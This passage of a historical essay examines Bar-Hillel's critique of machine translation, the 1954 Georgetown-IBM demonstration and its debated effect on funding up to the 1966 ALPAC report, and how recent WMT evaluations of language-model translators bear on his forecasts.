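He had become more worried about specialised dictionaries, one of his own remedies of 1954. He now warned that they were risky because they usually worked. If a Russian word almost always has one meaning in chemistry, the dictionary will offer only that meaning. When a chemist uses the word differently, the post-editor will see a plausible sentence and no alternative. He asked for tests before anyone claimed that such a method produced high-quality translations.

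### Forecasts, including his own

Reifler had told a congress in Oslo in August 1957 that it would not be "very long" before researchers solved the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages. Bar-Hillel strongly disagreed, and he illustrated the danger of "such prophecies" with another of Reifler's, a promise that in about two years a device would take in a whole printed page at a glance. By April 1959, when most of that time had passed, the best estimates Bar-Hillel knew of were that a reliable print reader was another five years away. The time Dostert had forecast for print-reading machines at the January 1954 demonstration had also just passed, though Bar-Hillel did not mention it.

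Bar-Hillel also objected to the name "USAF Automatic Language Translator Mark I", given to a large storage disc that an American company had developed for the Air Force. He called the name misleading because the disc was not a special translating device. The Air Force planned to use it with Reifler's dictionary. Bar-Hillel was less well informed about Reifler's work than about most others', as he had not been able to visit the group in Seattle and had not yet received its 600-page report.

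Bar-Hillel complained that promises stopped people from building something useful. In the paper attached to his report, he wrote that researchers had managed "to fool themselves and the agencies which sponsored their research" into waiting for full automation instead of settling for partly automated translation. In the published survey he softened "fool" to "misled". He singled out Warren Weaver for criticism because Weaver had no vested interest that could explain his optimism, which implied that others did.

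Yet he made his own promise in the survey, writing that with concentrated effort and pooled knowledge, translation centres could be making considerable use of computers at competitive cost within three to five years. He admitted that a similar estimate elsewhere in the survey was "somewhat irrational". By 1962 he had given this up, and wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that no partnership of computer and post-editor was economically feasible, or likely to become so soon unless researchers gave it much more thought. He was right about the print reader and about FAHQT in the near term, but his timetable for machine translation with post-editing was about as poor as the ones he criticised.

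### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel believed he could show that FAHQT was impossible, not just overdue. His example, in an appendix to the survey, was a very short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. The crucial sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and a play enclosure for small children. Any competent reader knows at once that John's box was in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

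Weaver had argued in 1949 that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. The words around "pen" do not determine its meaning by themselves. A reader also knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and no dictionary or program gave a computer that knowledge. He noted that Dostert's chapter on the Georgetown-IBM experiment had listed seven sources of information about a word's meaning, and that none would help here.

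A second example shows the weakness of relying on neighbouring words. A program might learn to interpret "pen" as a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appears nearby. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

When he put the argument to colleagues, they usually asked why one could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He conceded that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to make them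 in the same circumstances as a person.

Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program is the weak step in his argument. He showed that nobody in 1960 knew how to make a program handle sentences like his example, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts for the next few years but does not prove that no program ever could. He also wavered between calling FAHQT unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", in the body of the survey, and concluding only that it was out of the question for the foreseeable future, in the appendix that contains the argument. Present-day systems that learn from very large amounts of text usually handle such sentences correctly, so his claim about every imaginable program was too strong.

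The example also doesn't fully support the conclusion about quality. Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. He also accepted that human translators make mistakes and said he was comparing averages. If the hard cases are rare enough, a machine could get all of them wrong and still match the average translator. The argument is much stronger against a claim like Lukjanow's, that a program always finds the one right translation.

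### The next demonstration

In the 1962 essay Bar-Hillel also warned about demonstrations still to come. Because machine translation now carried so much prestige, he thought it likely that the United States and the Soviet Union would each try to impress the world that year by having a machine translate a whole article on chemistry or electronics, perhaps after reading the print itself. Newspapers would show the original page beside its "translation", few readers would be able to judge its quality, and many might take it for another sputnik. He wrote that those who did would be "badly deceived".

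In 1954, Bar-Hillel said that sceptics need not be convinced until a machine had translated a lengthy article. He later expected someone to produce such a translation, but thought it would still mislead people who could not compare it with the Russian original.

To "harden" his readers, he made a rough calculation for one page of a Russian scientific article with a hundred readers. He assumed that human and machine translation would each cost £2, and that a scientist's time was worth £1 an hour.

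| | Human translation | Machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | up to 2 hours | about 1 minute |
| Reading time per scientist | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Reading time for 100 scientists | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of that reading time | £10 | £20 |

In Bar-Hillel's example, the machine saves a translator two hours but wastes ten hours of scientists' time. He thought his figure of twelve extra minutes of reading per scientist was generous to the machine, since one report had estimated that machine output took about four times as long to read as a human translation.

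However, this result depends on there being a hundred readers. Each loses six minutes, so the machine would save time overall if a page had fewer than twenty readers, as some pages of Russian chemistry surely did.

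## Did the demonstration do the damage attributed to it?

Hutchins concludes that the January demonstration damaged machine translation, and Georgetown in particular. By his account, the publicity convinced outsiders that good automatic translation was only a few years away. US agencies then funded research without asking enough questions, and when the results disappointed them, they appointed a committee whose 1966 report ended most of the funding. The publicity certainly misled people, but it is much less clear that it caused the uncritical funding or the later cuts.

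### The case against it

In October 1955, Ornstein complained in Science that the publicity "tended to create the impression" that researchers had largely solved the problems of automatic translation, when much remained to be done. He still called the demonstration "tangible proof that machine translation is possible" and repeated Dostert's estimate of 100 rules for 20,000 words. But he thought machines were a long way from turning a Russian scientific book into acceptable English, and he doubted that any machine would ever translate fiction satisfactorily. Hutchins describes Ornstein as almost alone in warning the general public, although Hutchins also quotes Macdonald's caution and the Christian Science Monitor's editorial of January 1954.

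Bar-Hillel estimated that spending on machine translation grew from about $10,000 in 1952 to about $1.5 million in 1958 in the United States alone, where about 150 people were working on it. Hutchins writes that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA accepted optimistic predictions "far too uncritically". He also blames the demonstration for leading researchers to assume, without saying so, that they should aim for high-quality output, and so to neglect aids for human translators. Bar-Hillel had complained of the same neglect but had not attributed it to the demonstration.

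Harry Josselson, who ran a translation project at Wayne State University, made a more direct charge. In *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, Josselson (1971) wrote that the first experiments, beginning with Dostert's, "really did not prove anything" about FAHQT, because their makers had fitted the dictionary and grammar to a few short texts. He said early researchers nevertheless concluded that they needed only a larger dictionary and grammar. Josselson knew the field well, but he named nobody who had drawn this conclusion from the Georgetown sentences.

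### ALPAC's eleven sentences

The agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, in April 1964. In *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of its 1966 report for the National Academies, the committee printed unedited samples from four recent systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. The sample from what was essentially Georgetown's system listed "the maritime piglets" among the laboratory animals, where the Russian meant guinea pigs. The Air Force's system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".

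Below these samples, the committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 experiment, such as "They prepare ammonite", and pointed out that these were more readable than the output from ten years later. It called such early translations "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins calls this comparison invalid. Garvin had written the 1954 dictionary and codes for a small set of sentences, but the later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared them for. The older sentences would have been more readable even if the field had made great progress in between. Hutchins also noticed that none of the eleven sentences appears in the press reports or in the list Garvin published. The 1954 program could have produced them, and he suggests they came from another showing, perhaps in September 1954.

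He is right about the logic but a little hard on the committee, which he accuses of not acknowledging how artificial the experiment was. ALPAC did describe the eleven sentences as "simple, or selected, text", and added in a footnote that excellent output from such text was "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". The committee seems to have printed the sentences partly to explain why people had once been so hopeful. In a draft of the passage, its chairman, Pierce (1965), rejected a commentator's description of the earliest workers as "charlatans and crooks".

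The committee's verdict did not depend on the comparison either. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, identified its main basis as tests in which the psychologist John Carroll evaluated human and machine translations. The committee also cited a 1965 study in which people read English translations of Russian documents. In physics, readers of unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Post-editing reduced the comprehension gap to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

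ALPAC found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee calculated that human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output for any document with more than twenty readers. It would surely have reached the same conclusion without the 1954 demonstration.

Several sponsors had stopped funding machine translation before ALPAC reported. Government-funded projects ended at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Hutchins also thinks that ALPAC's total of $20 million for ten years of research is too high, because it included computer equipment, work abroad and the committee's own costs. He estimates that American research on machine translation received $12 million to $13 million.

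### What the makers said for themselves

In Dostert's defense, he had called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" from the start. Ornstein reports that he used the comparison repeatedly to discourage people from describing the results too glowingly. But in his own 1955 account, Dostert claimed that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". He also said it had provided a basis for coding dictionaries more widely and a theory for coding the syntax of several languages at once. Hutchins treats these as hopes for later research, since such a small experiment could not have established them.

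Garvin was more modest when he looked back in 1967. He argued that the experiment was realistic because its rules dealt with the two basic kinds of decision in translation, selecting equivalents and arranging words. But he acknowledged that the program searched only neighbouring items for clues, chose between at most two equivalents, and could rearrange only two adjacent items.

Garvin's treatment of Russian case endings shows how much he had left out. A translator has to decide whether an ending needs an English preposition, and then which one. The 1954 program made only the first decision, because Garvin had given each ending the single preposition that "impressionistically seemed the most frequent". When other groups later proposed translating whole texts this way, printing the most common equivalent and hoping it was right, Bar-Hillel attacked the practice.

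Garvin's colleagues responded to the suspicion of fakery by saying that the program really ran on the 701 as specified. This is a good answer to that suspicion, but it does not address Ornstein's complaint, which was about the conclusions that people drew from a real program.

When Georgetown's full-scale project began in 1956, its researchers, who knew the 1954 method best, studied the codes for a few months and decided not to continue with them. By January 1957 each of the four subgroups was trying its own method. The comparison with Kitty Hawk was therefore too generous, because the Wright brothers went on to improve the aircraft they had flown there. The change also counts against Josselson's charge, at least for Georgetown, because its researchers did not simply enlarge the old dictionary and grammar.

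Many critics assumed that Georgetown's systems of the 1960s descended from the 1954 program, and Hutchins thinks this mistake still hurts the group's reputation. Other researchers also suspected Georgetown of adjusting its systems for later demonstrations. The only clear case of deception that Hutchins mentions was by Lukjanow's group in September 1961, after she had left Georgetown to start her own company.

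### When the money arrived

Hutchins's two papers on the demonstration differ on how quickly it brought in funding. In 2006 he described funds from the CIA as its "immediate result". In 2004 he wrote that Georgetown had no official support for further research until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation made a grant with money that really came from the CIA.

The 2004 version fits the official record better. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics reported in *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) that the CIA had reviewed proposals from Georgetown, MIT and others in roughly the two years after the 1952 conference. The agency wanted a body with broader responsibilities to take the lead, and it reached an agreement with the Foundation only in early 1956. Dostert therefore waited almost two and a half years after the demonstration for funding. Attracting funds had probably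 been one of his main aims. The publicity may have helped, but so may his friendship with Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA.

Georgetown's first grant was about $400,000 over three years, or some $133,000 a year if spread evenly. That is less than a tenth of Bar-Hillel's figure for American spending in 1958, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. In 1954, while Dostert was still waiting, the Foundation gave a grant to MIT and the Air Force paid for work on an automatic Russian dictionary at Harvard. Neither group had held a press demonstration.

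The agencies had strong reasons of their own to fund machine translation. CIA scientists were already discussing a translating machine in 1951, and by 1960 the agency estimated that the Soviet Union was publishing about 780 million words of scientific and technical literature a year. The CIA told the House committee that it wanted a usable product soon, even one "far short of a perfect translation", and would leave better results to a longer programme.

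Dulles sounds more like the uncritical sponsor Hutchins describes. He wrote to the Foundation's director that leaders in electronic research had assured him unsolved technological problems need not delay a machine "once the linguistic research has been started". He may also have had the 701 in mind, but in the passage the committee quoted he relied on the engineers. Researchers had also become too hopeful without IBM's publicity, since Bar-Hillel traced their illusions to results from 1951 and 1952.

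### What it helped to start

Hutchins blames the demonstration but also credits it with stimulating research at MIT, the University of Washington, the Ramo-Wooldridge company, Birkbeck College in London, Milan and Cambridge. This is too generous, because at least half of these groups had already begun. Reifler had been working on the subject at Washington since 1949, Yngve had taken over from Bar-Hillel at MIT in July 1953, and Booth of Birkbeck had been experimenting with punched cards since 1948. The publicity may have made it easier for them to expand.

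The case that the demonstration influenced Soviet research is stronger. Dmitri Panov, who directed a Soviet institute of scientific information, visited IBM in New York early in 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. That October he wrote a survey of the prospects for computing which, according to Hutchins, prompted the KGB to support research on translation. Stalin's death the year before had already made such work easier, so the demonstration was not the only cause.

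Panov's group ran its first trials late in 1955, translating English into Russian. Their system also started with a small dictionary and simple rules, but it recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, allowed more than two equivalents for a word, and kept the general grammar separate from the dictionary. These choices let them extend the system to new subjects, which Garvin's codes had not allowed. Americans at the time thought that Soviet interest had in turn prompted Georgetown's 1956 grant.

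Hutchins claims at most that the demonstration marked the beginning of machine translation as a field that people considered worth funding. The House committee treated it as a milestone, while noting its 250-word vocabulary and six rules. The demonstration probably brought some spending forward and made the subject respectable to people who had never heard of it. But American agencies would probably have paid for most of the research anyway, and that research would have run into the same difficulties.

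### Bar-Hillel's forecast today

In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel predicted that his old group at MIT would have to study learning machines if it kept aiming at fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT). He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently produce high-quality translations, but he did not claim that learning would be enough. In his conclusion, he mentioned a possible breakthrough from learning machines and called such speculations exciting, but did not pursue them.

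The requirement has held up well. The leading translation systems are now large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text instead of following codes a linguist wrote for each word. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has many systems translate the same unseen texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They used recent material where they could, kept whole documents together and, for news, speech and social media, picked the texts that looked hardest to translate. Professional annotators then marked the errors.

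Human translations reached the top-ranked group in six of the 15 language pairs that people judged, and at least one machine did better than them in the other nine. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Bar-Hillel had defined high quality by the average work of a qualified translator, and by that standard machines have achieved FAHQT for many languages and kinds of text. Although he correctly predicted that it would not come soon, he was wrong to say it could never be attained.

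*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, says the best systems have mostly "solved" an older WMT test covering 55 languages and dialects, and calls the 2026 test significantly harder. Mistakes are still common on the 2026 test. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 errors that annotators marked across 48 systems, about half of them major, although that total includes weak systems as well as strong ones.

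The writers of the 1950s would have been surprised by which texts are hardest for machines to translate. In 2025 speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors, while literary texts, which Ornstein had thought beyond any machine, were the easiest. However, the English literary source was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not selected the literary texts for difficulty.

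Bar-Hillel's post-editor has not disappeared either. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports rankings of translations by a language model. Machine output that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The model may rank translations higher simply because they stay close to the structure of the original, and the paper leaves that question to human evaluators.

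Bar-Hillel's complaint about selected demonstrations did not depend on his forecast, and it has held up better. WMT's organisers now run roughly the kind of outside test he asked for, and for 2026 they planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously bad outliers (WMT 2026). Cohere's researchers chose the 2026 test because it came out after they had finished building their model, a safeguard that Dostert and Garvin's sentences could not provide.

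Even with unseen texts, it matters whether people or automatic metrics judge the translations. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. When Kocmi and colleagues had people assess the same translations, it fell considerably below the best.
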